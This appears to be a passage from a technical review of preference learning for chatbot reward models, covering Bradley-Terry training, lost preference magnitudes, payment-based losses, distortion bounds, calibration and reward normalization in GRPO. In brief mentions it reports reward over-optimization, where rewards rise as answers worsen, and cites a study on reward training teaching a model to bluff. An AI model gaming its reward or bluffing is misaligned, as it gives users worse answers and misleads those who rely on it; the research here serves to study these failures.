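Although most people prefer A to B, the model ranks B higher because B wins 70 percent of its comparisons overall and A wins 60 percent. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley-Terry training on a mixed population always ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. When people compare all pairs equally often, an answer's Borda count is its average win rate against the others. Most people also prefer B to C, so the model can contradict the majority even when majority preferences contain no cycle.

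More data don't reveal that a Bradley-Terry model is wrong. Pukdee and colleagues trained networks on simulated preferences that either followed the model or departed from it in a way that left the best-fitting scores unchanged. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the networks' scores approached the best-fitting values equally well in both cases. The average error in predicted win rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the model was right, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 when it was wrong. A developer who saw the scores settle would have no reason to suspect a problem. Checking the predicted win rates against real ones requires several labels per pair.

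The way a company builds its pairs can suggest when the Bradley-Terry model may not fit the win rates. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model fits if, for any given prompt, the preferred and rejected answers come from two independent sources, such as a strong chatbot and a weak one. They doubt the model when someone produced the preferred answer by editing the rejected one, because the two answers are closely related.

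## When does the missing magnitude select the wrong model?

A company often has to choose between two versions of a chatbot, each of which answers some prompts better. The right choice depends on how much those prompts matter, which comparisons don't record (see Section 7). Whitfill and Slocum illustrate this with two chatbots and three prompts. Chatbot A avoids a dangerous error in medical advice, while B gives slightly more polished answers to the other two prompts. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A's lead on the medical prompt is worth 100 and each of B's leads is worth 0.2, so A is better by 99.6 in total.

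In general, A is the better chatbot overall if

(number of prompts A wins) × (A's average lead) > (number of prompts B wins) × (B's average lead)

Comparisons supply the number of wins on each side but not the average leads.

### Why no training method can fix this

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the best chatbot from comparisons alone. Suppose two chatbots differ on only two prompts. Chatbot 1 gives better advice on storing rice, and chatbot 2 writes a better poem. Two developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, but they disagree about how much each difference matters.

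| Developer | Value of chatbot 1's lead on rice | Value of chatbot 2's lead on the poem | Better chatbot overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a health app | 10 | 1 | Chatbot 1 |
| Makes a writing app | 1 | 10 | Chatbot 2 |

Both developers prefer chatbot 1's advice and chatbot 2's poem, so their comparisons are identical, however many they make. A training method that uses only comparisons receives the same data from both developers and returns the same chatbot, which is wrong for one of them. Choosing a chatbot at random doesn't help, because the choice will still be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

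In the theorem, Whitfill and Slocum consider a single developer, whose priorities could be those in either row of the table, rather than disagreement between people. The theorem also assumes that people compare without error. If labelers made mistakes at rates that depended on how much each difference mattered, the win rates would reveal the missing weights, but Section 7 gave reasons to doubt that mistakes follow this pattern. The theorem shows only that every method must sometimes fail, not how often or how badly. If the company could build a third chatbot with the better rice advice and the better poem, both developers would want it, and comparisons would be enough to identify it.

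### Constants and scales

Some of what comparisons leave open is harmless. Whitfill and Slocum show that two sets of rewards put all possible chatbots in the same order exactly when

r₁(prompt, answer) = a · r₂(prompt, answer) + b(prompt)

where a is a single positive number and b can differ from prompt to prompt.

The constant b is harmless because every chatbot has to answer every prompt. Adding 50 to the reward of every answer to the medical prompt raises both chatbots' totals by 50, so A stays 99.6 ahead. Multiplying all rewards by the same a is also harmless, like converting dollars to cents. But a has to be the same for every prompt. If we multiply the rewards by 1,000 on one of the prompts that B wins, B's lead there grows from 0.2 to 200, and B leads overall by 100.2.

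A reward model can therefore give poems much higher rewards than rice advice without affecting the choice of chatbot. The choice goes wrong when a reward difference of 1 stands for a large improvement on one prompt and a trivial one on another.

Whitfill and Slocum also looked for trade-offs between prompts in real training. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, and tracked the loss on 100 comparisons kept out of training. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27 percent of the prompts ended higher than it began. Improving some answers may have made others worse, but mislabeled pairs and training noise could also explain the increases.

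### Asking what a better answer is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to train on the payments from Section 7, the most that labelers would give to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Their five labelers reported that naming an amount took 6 to 10 percent longer than a plain comparison. Training then uses a different loss from the one in Section 1:

loss = ( r(prompt, better answer) − r(prompt, worse answer) − payment )²

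A payment-based loss pushes the difference in reward between two answers toward the amount of the payment, whereas the standard loss uses only which answer won. With accurate payments for every prompt and pair of answers, this method always finds the best available chatbot. Whitfill and Slocum tested a version of DPO that uses this kind of loss.

In their most direct test, two chatbots differed on only three prompts. Labelers compared the answers to each prompt, named their payments, and then said which chatbot they preferred overall. Training on payments favored the preferred chatbot in 90.3 percent of 401 cases, and training on comparisons in 83.3 percent. In the 48 cases where the two methods chose different chatbots, training on payments was right 92 percent of the time and training on comparisons 33 percent. These figures add up to more than 100 percent, apparently because either choice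 counted as right when a labeler had no overall preference. If so, payments alone were right in 32 cases and comparisons alone in 4.

The result shows that people's payments fit their overall judgments, but people may have made those judgments partly by adding up amounts they had just named. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results, which makes it more likely that the result is due to chance.

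In a second experiment, an existing reward model replaced the human judges and supplied either the exact difference between two answers' scores or only the winner. Training on exact differences produced an average reward about 50 percent higher than training on winners, and it achieved more in 2,000 steps than the other method did in 14,000. Accurate magnitudes are therefore very useful, but the experiment doesn't show that people can supply them.

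The third experiment trained chatbots on the labelers' real comparisons and payments.

| Test | Trained on comparisons | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, with each pair weighted by its payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

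Training on payments did better on substance and worse on style, which fits the theory, but the evidence is weak. Both chatbots favored the preferred answer only slightly more than half the time, and both lost more than nine in ten contests on Arena-Hard. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, both favored the preferred answer only 34 percent of the time, which casts doubt on the test. The two chatbots scored within half a point of each other on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

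The payment data also has weaknesses. The payments were hypothetical, although Whitfill and Slocum cite research that real and hypothetical payments usually don't differ much. The dataset mixes amounts of money from some labelers with values that others gave relative to a reference improvement worth 1. On a small shared set of pairs, labelers agreed about 67 percent of the time. Arbitrary numbers can also shift the prices people name, as described in Section 3.

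A rich labeler may offer more than a poor one for the same improvement, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's payments by their standard deviation to make them comparable between people. This assumes that the labelers saw similarly serious errors. If one happened to see more serious errors than another, the division also erases real differences, as it does with ratings (see Section 3). Each pair used in training had only one labeler, so the data can't separate the labeler's habits from the importance of the pair.

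Labelers also have to recognize how much the difference between two answers matters. In the researchers' example of a high payment, the worse answer was "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message that is obviously worth much less than a real answer. But a labeler who doesn't know that a piece of medical advice is dangerous will offer too little to replace it, and might also pick the wrong answer in a comparison.

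### Prompts as voters

A chatbot with limited flexibility faces these trade-offs across all its prompts at once. Suppose it has several skills, or general ways of answering, but can't distinguish the prompts that need each one. Training then resembles an election in which prompts are the voters and skills are the candidates. The table gives the value of three skills on three prompts.

| Skill | Easy prompt 1 | Easy prompt 2 | Hard prompt | Total value | Share of comparisons won |
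|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 67% |
| Check each step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 50% |
| Use a specialist method | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 33% |

Checking each step has the highest total, but it is not the best skill on any single prompt. Standard training favors the skill with the highest Borda count, or average win rate, so it picks direct answers. A better way of counting votes wouldn't solve the problem, because every comparison would come out the same if checking were worth only 0.1 on each prompt, and in that case direct answers would be the right choice.

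Voting theorists measure such losses by distortion, the best achievable average value divided by the average value of what a method chooses. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means the method achieves half of what was possible. Distortion can grow with the square root of the number of skills, even with unlimited comparisons and no errors.

To see why, suppose the prompts are divided into √m equal groups, each with a different favorite skill. The ranking for each prompt puts its group's favorite first and the other skills in a fixed order. A training method uses all these rankings to set the probability that the chatbot uses each skill. The probabilities of the √m favorites add up to at most 1, so at least one favorite has a probability of 1/√m or less.

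Now suppose that this neglected skill is worth almost 1 to the group that ranks it first, and that the other skills are worth almost nothing to that group. Suppose also that all the other groups are nearly indifferent, with every skill worth about 1/m. These values fit the rankings, provided that tiny differences put the skills in the right order. Ignoring those differences, we get

average value of the trained chatbot ≤ (1/√m) · (1/√m) + 1/m = 2/m

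average value of always using the neglected skill ≥ 1/√m

The distortion is therefore at least √m/2, which is 5 for 100 skills and 50 for 10,000. The values on each prompt add up to 1, so the loss doesn't depend on some prompts having more total value than others.

A chatbot that can tell some kinds of prompt apart is still vulnerable if the prompts far outnumber both its skills and the kinds it can tell apart. The groups can then be spread almost evenly over those kinds, and much the same argument applies within each kind.

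Mistakes in the comparisons don't necessarily help either. In one version of the Bradley-Terry model, A beats B with probability u(A) / (u(A) + u(B)), where u(A) is the value of answer A. Doubling all the values on one prompt leaves its win rates unchanged, so the win rates again leave each prompt's scale undetermined. If the total value can differ between prompts, the distortion can grow in proportion to m rather than √m.

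These worst cases assume the values least favorable to the method. They show that comparisons alone can't guarantee a good result, but an ordinary chatbot may lose less than this.

### When users want different things

A similar loss can occur on a single prompt when users differ. Gölz and colleagues assume that a chatbot is flexible enough to choose its answer to each prompt separately, which rules out trade-offs between prompts. Each user values every answer between 0 and 1 and compares answers according to a personal Bradley-Terry model:

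P(user picks A over B) = σ( c · (value of A − value of B) )

The constant c sets how reliably people pick the answer they value more. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(c/2) · (1 + e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c))

when there are many possible answers. The table gives this limit for several values of c.

| c | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
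|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

The guarantee gets worse as comparisons become more reliable, because error-free choices don't show the strength of a preference (see Section 7).

For example, suppose c is 5 and about 9 percent of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 91 percent value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.04. The first group picks A over another answer 99 percent of the time and the second group 45 percent of the time, which gives A an overall win rate of 50 percent. All other pairs are also evenly split, so the data don't distinguish A from the other answers. But A's average value is 0.092, about two and a half times the 0.036 of any other answer.

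This problem comes from the logistic curve that turns differences in value into win rates (Section 7). According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of the field, any curve other than a straight line causes the problem, even with only one prompt and two answers.

Gölz and colleagues show that when c is large, the usual method, which trains a reward model and then trains the chatbot to maximize its reward, can have a distortion of about c, twice the unavoidable amount. DPO has the same distortion in their analysis. The distortion can be far greater when the chatbot also has to stay close to its original behavior. Suppose again that c is 5, and that a prompt has three possible answers.

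| Users | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

B wins 3.6 percent of its comparisons against C, and A wins 3.2 percent. If nearly all the comparisons involve C, the reward model scores B above A, even though A would beat B 71 percent of the time. This mistake does no harm if the chatbot can give C. But if the original chatbot almost never gives C and must stay close to that behavior during training, it can only choose between A and B, and training moves it to B. The average value is then less than a sixth of what A would give.

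This example works only if most of the labelers' comparisons involve an answer that the chatbot rarely gives. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how large the loss can be when the compared answers come from the original chatbot, as they often do in practice.

Nash learning from human feedback avoids the extra loss. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats on average, instead of scoring each answer. Its distortion never exceeds the limit in the table, whether or not there is a restriction on how far the chatbot can move. No method that uses only comparisons can therefore have a better worst case, but Nash learning still can't recover the strength of preferences that the comparisons left out.

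The same problem affects public rankings of chatbots. Chatbot Arena fits one Bradley-Terry model to votes from many users on many tasks, so its top chatbot can be less useful on average than a lower-ranked one. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) proves that repeated votes by the same user on the same task would solve the problem, but notes that an early release of Chatbot Arena's data had fewer than three votes per user. The number of repeats needed grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average value between two chatbots, so halving the gap adds only a fixed number of repeats. However, each repeat has to be a fresh judgment, not one made from memory.

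Response times might also reveal the strength of a preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that, under its model of how people decide, adding response times to choices reduces the distortion to 1. But *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that response time was not a useful signal of strength in a real dataset of text comparisons, possibly because labelers were answering other questions at the same time.

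### When order is enough

The missing magnitudes don't matter when there is nothing to trade off. If one chatbot gives the better answer to every prompt, it is better overall, however large or small its leads are. Magnitudes also don't matter when users share a favorite answer. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) propose a method that gives different groups of users different mixes of answers. They prove that the method's distortion for a group approaches 1 as comparisons accumulate, provided that nearly all the group's members have the same favorite, even if they disagree about everything else, and that the chatbot is free to give it.

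A test of the method used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one error-free comparison per person. The ratings also showed how well each method served six overlapping groups, such as coffee experts and people with children. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which gave everyone the same mix. But serving the four coffees at random, without learning from any comparisons, gave 1.12, only slightly worse than the new method.

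The order of the answers can also be enough if a chatbot is flexible enough to improve each answer separately. When users share the same tastes, comparisons identify the best answer to every prompt, and the chatbot can learn to give it. But training usually penalizes the chatbot for moving away from its original behavior, so the size of a reward difference matters too (see Section 7). If labelers find safe and dangerous medical advice hard to tell apart, the reward difference will be small, and the trained chatbot may still give the dangerous advice fairly often.

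The reward model may also be too inflexible to fit every comparison. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a proof that a reward model which scores answers from a fixed list of features can misorder two answers even when every labeler agrees on the correct order. The same few parameters have to fit all the comparisons, and getting that pair wrong can reduce the total loss.

When trade-offs are unavoidable, counting wins still works if the stakes are similar on the prompts that each chatbot wins. By the inequality at the start of this section, a chatbot that wins 60 percent of prompts is better overall unless the other chatbot's average lead on the prompts it wins is more than 1.5 times as large. The stakes can vary greatly from prompt to prompt, as long as neither chatbot wins most of the important ones. Knowing which answer was better was usually enough even in Whitfill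 and Slocum's three-prompt experiment, where training on comparisons and training on payments favored the same chatbot in 353 of 401 cases. Counting wins is most likely to fail when one version of a chatbot improves the style of many answers and the other prevents a few serious errors.

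## How does the loss affect the calibration of a reward model?

Researchers call a reward model calibrated in at least three senses. A model has probability calibration if its predictions about which answer people will prefer match the rates at which they actually choose. For example, if it gives one answer about storing rice a reward of 2 and another a reward of 1, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 73 percent of people will prefer the first. A model has magnitude calibration if reward differences are proportional to differences in real value, so that a difference of 2 is worth twice as much as a difference of 1 on every prompt. It has level calibration if a given reward means the same quality everywhere, so that a rice answer and a poem that each have a reward of 2 are equally good of their kind.

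The standard loss from Section 1 targets only probability calibration. If a share p of labelers prefer answer A, and A's reward exceeds B's by d, the average loss is

−p · ln σ(d) − (1 − p) · ln(1 − σ(d))

The slope of this loss with respect to d is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest when the predicted rate σ(d) equals the actual rate p. The formula doesn't include the value of the answers, and adding a constant to both rewards doesn't change d. Reward differences are proportional to differences in value only if people's error rates happen to have the right relation to value, which Section 7 gave reasons to doubt.

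Other losses fit rewards to different targets. The payment loss in Section 8 fits reward differences to stated amounts of money. A developer can also train on ratings by minimizing the squared difference between each reward and the rating a person gave.

| Training loss | Probability calibration | Magnitude calibration | Level calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard comparison loss | Yes | Only if error rates reflect value | No |
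| Squared error on payments | No | Yes, if the payments are accurate | No |
| Squared error on ratings | No | Yes, if every rating point is worth the same | Yes, if raters use the scale alike on every prompt |

### Checking the predicted rates

Checking the win rate of a single pair takes several labels (Section 7). With one label per pair, researchers can still run a weaker check by pooling pairs with similar predictions. They group the pairs by the predicted chance that the model's favored answer wins, then count how often it did win in each group. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the predicted and observed win rates, weighted by the number of pairs in each group. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) computes it with ten groups.

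Here is an invented example with 1,000 pairs in five groups.

| Predicted chance that the favorite wins | Pairs | Favorites that won | Gap in points | Prediction after halving the reward differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 300 | 53% | 2 | 53% |
| 65% | 250 | 58% | 7 | 58% |
| 75% | 200 | 63% | 12 | 63% |
| 85% | 150 | 70% | 15 | 70% |
| 95% | 100 | 81% | 14 | 81% |

The expected calibration error is 0.30 × 2 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.20 × 12 + 0.15 × 15 + 0.10 × 14, or 8.4 points. The model is overconfident because its reward differences are about twice as large as the labels support. Halving them brings every prediction within half a point of the outcome without changing which answer the model favors in any pair.

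A low calibration error can hide mistakes that cancel out. Suppose a reward model gives its preferred response an 80 percent chance of winning in a group of pairs, half about spelling and half about medical advice. If the preferred response wins 90 percent of the spelling pairs and 70 percent of the medical ones, the group as a whole looks perfectly calibrated. A useless model can also have no calibration error, for example if it predicts 50 percent for every pair and picks its preferred response by coin toss.

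The published measurements mostly test something slightly different from preference rates. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports results on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The baseline, the language model Qwen-2.5-32B, had a calibration error of 26.7 percent and an accuracy of 69.6 percent. A reward model that predicts probabilities for ordered grades of quality had an error of 10.6 percent and an accuracy of 81.0 percent, and a further-tuned version had an error of 5.2 percent and an accuracy of 90.9 percent. The calibration test merged the grades into bad, normal and good and compared them with labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. The figures therefore describe confidence about an answer's grade, which is closer to level calibration than to predicting how many people will prefer A to B.

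Thies and colleagues tested Bradley-Terry reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four answers and only one is correct. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This relationship was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Because every prompt has a known correct answer, the test measures whether a model is right, for example, 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. It can't show whether the model's confidence reflects how divided people are about a pair.

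The formula printed in the paper's appendix divides each answer's reward by the sum of the four rewards, whereas a Bradley-Terry reward model implies dividing e^reward by the sum of the four exponentials. With rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the printed formula gives the best answer a 40 percent chance, and adding 10 to every reward lowers that to 28 percent. With exponentials, the chance is 64 percent in both cases. The researchers may have taken exponentials before applying the formula. If they didn't, their calibration errors depend partly on the overall level of the rewards, which the loss leaves arbitrary.

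### What each use of the reward requires

How much calibration a developer needs depends on what the rewards are for. The table shows how shifting or stretching the rewards affects six common uses.

| Use | Add 5 to all rewards on one prompt | Double all rewards on every prompt | Double all rewards on one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best of n answers | No effect | No effect | No effect |
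| Train with a penalty for leaving the original chatbot | No effect | Same as halving β | Same as halving β for that prompt |
| Train on rewards divided by their spread | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Compare two chatbots' average rewards on the same prompts | No effect | Same winner | Can change the winner |
| Accept answers above a fixed reward | Changes decisions | Changes decisions | Changes decisions |
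| Add the reward to a second one | No effect within the prompt | Changes the balance | Changes the balance on that prompt |

Picking the best of n answers needs only the right order within each prompt (see Section 7).

Penalized training requires more of the reward model, because the size of the differences between rewards affects how often the chatbot gives each answer. A constant added to every reward on a prompt cancels out in the formula in Section 7. The formula divides each reward by β, the strength of the penalty, so tripling every reward has the same effect as dividing β by three.

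Even perfect probability calibration doesn't guarantee a sensible result. In Section 7, 95 percent of labelers picked a correctly spelled answer over a misspelled one, but only 70 percent recognized the sounder medical advice. Suppose the original chatbot gives the worse answer 90 percent of the time in both cases. Training with β at 1 raises the share of correctly spelled answers from 10 to 68 percent, but the share of sound medical answers only to 21 percent. A smaller β would raise both figures, but developers normally use one β for all prompts, so they can't increase the share of sound medical answers without also training harder for correct spelling.

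Shifts leave a comparison of two chatbots' average rewards unaffected only when both chatbots answer the same prompts, as in Section 8. They can distort the trend when a company tracks its chatbot's average reward from month to month, because the prompts can change. If users start asking for more poems, and the reward model gives poems high rewards, the average rises even though no answer has improved.

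Applying a fixed threshold to rewards requires level calibration. For example, a company might send any answer with a reward below zero to a human reviewer, or refuse to show it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single Bradley-Terry reward isn't the probability that an answer is correct, so such uses need an extra step to convert rewards into probabilities.

Rewards from different models need comparable scales if they are to be added together. Suppose answer A gets 3 for helpfulness and −0.5 for safety, and answer B gets 1 and 0.5. A wins by 2.5 to 1.5. If the safety scores were four times as large, B would win by 3 to 1. A developer can't determine which balance is right from comparisons of safety alone and helpfulness alone.

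### Why the differences keep growing

When labelers disagree about a pair, the loss is lowest at a finite reward difference d. If 73 percent prefer A, their labels raise d, the other 27 percent lower it, and the two effects balance at d = 1. When every label favors A, the loss keeps falling as d grows. Its slope is −(1 − σ(d)), which is −0.27 at d = 1, −0.05 at d = 3 and −0.007 at d = 5. The slope shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. In the simplest case, where training adjusts d directly, each further unit takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before.

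Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so labels can conflict only between similar pairs, such as two prompts about storing food where labelers made opposite choices. A large network trained on the same data many times can learn to tell those pairs apart and fit each label separately. Its reward differences then grow beyond what the labels support, as in the invented table above.

Growing reward differences don't affect a developer who only keeps the best of n answers, as long as the order stays the same. In penalized training, they act like a shrinking β and can contribute to over-optimization, in which rewards keep rising while the answers get worse. Suppose the original chatbot gives a bad answer 1 percent of the time, and the reward model wrongly prefers that answer. If its reward is 1 higher than that of all the others, training with β at 1 raises its share to 2.7 percent.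 If the difference has grown to 5, its share rises to 60 percent.

Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, ran into this problem with a reward model that scores images from 0 to 10. They first trained it to raise the Bradley-Terry probability that the preferred image wins. Training kept raising the preferred images' scores and lowering the rejected images' scores, even for pairs already in the right order. Because the scale is bounded, scores piled up towards 0 and 10, which the researchers call score polarization.

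One method replaces the objective with one that stops rewarding a wider gap between scores once it passes a set margin. The model scores each image in a pair eight times, and each score earns full credit if it falls on the correct side of the other image's average by more than that margin. The margin was 0.05 of the normalized scale for generated images and zero for edited ones. On two image-generation benchmarks, this training stage raised accuracy from 70.1 to 71.2 percent and from 65.8 to 67.9 percent. The new objective limits how far scores grow apart, but it doesn't recover how much better one image is than the other, because a trivial flaw and a grave one stop earning credit at the same point.

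*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) identifies missing reward normalization as a common factor in over-optimization when training uses comparisons without a separate reward model. Normalizing rewards in DPO and a related method gave better trade-offs between the quality of generated text and benchmark performance. The analysis doesn't cover methods that generate new answers during training.

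Squeezing rewards together has a drawback too, because it can slow training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) explains that accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, but the strength of the training signal depends on how much they vary among the answers a chatbot gives. A reward model that ranks every answer correctly but scores them all between 1.00 and 1.01 trains the chatbot slowly unless the developer rescales its rewards. Multiplying rewards by c multiplies their variance by c², so researchers usually normalize rewards before comparing models.

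### Dividing rewards by their spread

Many developers now rescale rewards separately for every prompt. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model or program scores them, and training uses

advantage = (reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Subtracting the average reward removes any constant added to the rewards of all answers to a prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of those rewards, as two invented groups of four answers show.

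| Difference between the answers | Rewards | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two poems have a slightly better comma | 2.00, 2.00, 2.01, 2.01 | 0.005 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| Two answers on rice give a dangerous storage time | −3, −3, 2, 2 | 2.5 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |

The comma and the dangerous advice affect the chatbot's training equally, although one score gap is 500 times the other. Even if the reward model's magnitudes were perfectly calibrated, their information about which prompts matter more would be lost. The relative sizes of gaps within a group are preserved. If the four rice answers scored −3, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, the dangerous one would get an advantage of −1.7 and the others between 0.5 and 0.6.

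Small gaps are also the most likely to be noise. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trained image generators this way and found that reward models often give nearly identical scores to similar images. Each training step is divided by the standard deviation of the scores, so tiny gaps became large advantages, which the paper calls an "illusory advantage". One reward model's scores rose steadily while the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style, and another encouraged oversaturated colors.

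To fix this, they compare the images in a group pair by pair and use each image's win rate as its reward. They report less over-optimization and a 5.84 percent improvement on their own benchmark. But they still divide by the standard deviation. If the comparisons rank four images in a strict order, the win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the advantages are −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, whether the images differ a little or a lot. The method discards magnitude on purpose, which makes sense if small gaps in the reward model's scores are meaningless but loses information if they reflect real differences.

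The same effect occurs without a learned reward model. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), which studies when training on checkable rewards teaches a model to bluff, finds that the division gives a large push to a group whose rewards barely differ. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) shows that the division makes the advantage a biased estimate, and suggests dropping prompts whose answers have similar rewards, using reward models that discriminate better, or changing the division.

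Leaving out the division isn't clearly better when the reward model was trained on comparisons. The push would then depend on the size of the reward difference, so the spelling error would again count more than three times as much as the poor medical advice. Dividing makes the two count equally, which is closer to the truth but still wrong. A developer can be confident that using the magnitudes will help only if those magnitudes are reliable.

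### Rescaling after training

The simplest correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling. A developer divides every reward difference by one number, T, chosen so that the predicted rates fit a set of comparisons not used in training. In the invented calibration table, T is 2. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested the correction on language models that moderate content. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so all the models were badly overconfident. Scaling cut their calibration error to between about a third and a sixth of its original size, without changing any decision or the order of the items.

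Temperature scaling doesn't change which of n answers a reward model scores highest. In penalized training, it has the same effect as multiplying the penalty coefficient β, which developers tune anyway, by the temperature T. It is more useful when someone needs the predicted rates themselves, for example to decide which pairs to send to more labelers.

Isotonic regression is more flexible. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes it as learning a curve from predicted to observed rates, requiring only that the curve never fall. The method can correct a model that is overconfident about close pairs and underconfident about obvious ones. But it gives all pairs with the same prediction the same correction, so it can't separate the spelling pairs from the medical ones either.

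*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each prompt its own scale. Most prompts have only one pair, too little to estimate a scale, so a small network predicts it from the prompt's text and subject. The researchers fit this network to the preferences of auxiliary chatbots, each on prompts it had not trained on. The scale, which must lie between 1/2 and 2, reflects how noisy comparisons are on similar prompts, not how much is at stake.

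### Levels across prompts

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) found that reward levels are partly informative, even though comparisons within a prompt leave them open. For six reward models, three trained on comparisons and three on ratings, it measured how much of the variation in rewards lay between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot answers, the share was between 34 and 64 percent, so the models gave the answers to some prompts much higher rewards on average than the answers to others. For human ratings of the same answers, the share was about zero, which means that people rated the answers to different prompts about equally good on average.

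The comparison loss can't be the only cause, because the models trained on ratings showed the same pattern. So did two Claude models that gave ratings as judges, with shares of 46 and 50 percent.

These levels make thresholds hard to transfer. A threshold that kept 30 percent of the answers in one half of an older dataset, HelpSteer, kept 26 to 35 percent in the other half. For five of the six models, the same threshold kept 46 to 60 percent on HelpSteer2. Some of that increase may reflect better answers, since the two datasets contain answers from different sources.

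An obvious correction is centering, which subtracts the average reward of other answers to the same prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested it on 378 HelpSteer prompts with four answers each, and calculated the average from twelve newly generated answers per prompt. They kept the 30 percent of answers with the highest rewards and looked up people's helpfulness ratings for them, on a scale from 0 to 4.

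| Selection method | Average helpfulness of the kept answers |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.83 |
| By reward, six models | 3.20 to 3.33 |
| By the human ratings themselves | 3.73 |

Centering changed no ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the result for every model, by 0.15 to 0.33 points for the three trained on comparisons and by 0.07 to 0.15 for the three trained on ratings. The reward levels that the comparison loss does not determine were therefore far from random, probably because a network computes all its rewards with the same parameters. If completeness raises an answer's reward within a prompt, it also raises the rewards on prompts where every answer is complete.

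HelpSteer suits raw rewards better than HelpSteer2 does because its human ratings differ more from prompt to prompt. Centering, like standardizing each rater's scores in Section 3, assumes that every group is equally good, and it does harm when that is false. The same risk applies to *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which normalizes rewards within each type of task before choosing prompts with low rewards for training. There was reason to distrust the raw rewards, since about 90 percent of the paper's new prompts had rewards above 0.5, which was supposed to mean that the chatbot's answer beat a reference answer presumed to be the best possible.

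Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried to fix levels during training. With squared error on ratings, the loss for a prompt splits into two parts. The first measures error in the reward differences between the prompt's answers, and the second measures the gap between their average reward and their average rating. The researchers trained otherwise identical models with the correct average ratings, with those averages shuffled among prompts, or without the second part. They used 5,239 HelpSteer prompts for training and 1,123 for testing.

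At the larger of two model sizes, training on correct averages raised the helpfulness of the kept answers by 0.12 points over training without averages and by 0.11 over training on shuffled ones. The model trained without averages ordered answers to the same prompt slightly better, with 76.1 percent of pairs right against 75.3 percent. It would therefore have scored higher on a benchmark that tests only order within prompts, even though its reward levels were worse. In a separate experiment on HelpSteer2 pairs, the model trained on correct averages selected answers rated 0.18 points higher than those selected by a model trained with the standard comparison loss.

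Nobody has yet shown that better selection produces a better chatbot. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared chatbots trained on answers chosen using raw rewards with chatbots trained on answers chosen using centered rewards, and detected no difference.

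## Which ways of asking recover magnitude without losing reliability?

To choose between two chatbots, a developer needs a reward difference of a given size to be worth the same on every prompt, but doesn't need an absolute score for every answer (Section 8). The developer can therefore keep the comparison and collect extra information about the size of the difference. One option is to ask labelers about their willingness to pay. Simpler options are to ask for a grade, a number or a second comparison, or to infer the size of the difference from how long the labeler takes.

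### Graded comparisons

In a graded comparison, a labeler picks the better answer and says whether it is, for example, slightly better, better or much better. The developer then has to decide what those words are worth. For its chatbot Llama 2, Meta put a margin inside the standard loss in 2023. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, tested that method against one that uses the grade as a weight:

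margin loss = −ln σ(d − m)

weighted loss = −m · ln σ(d)

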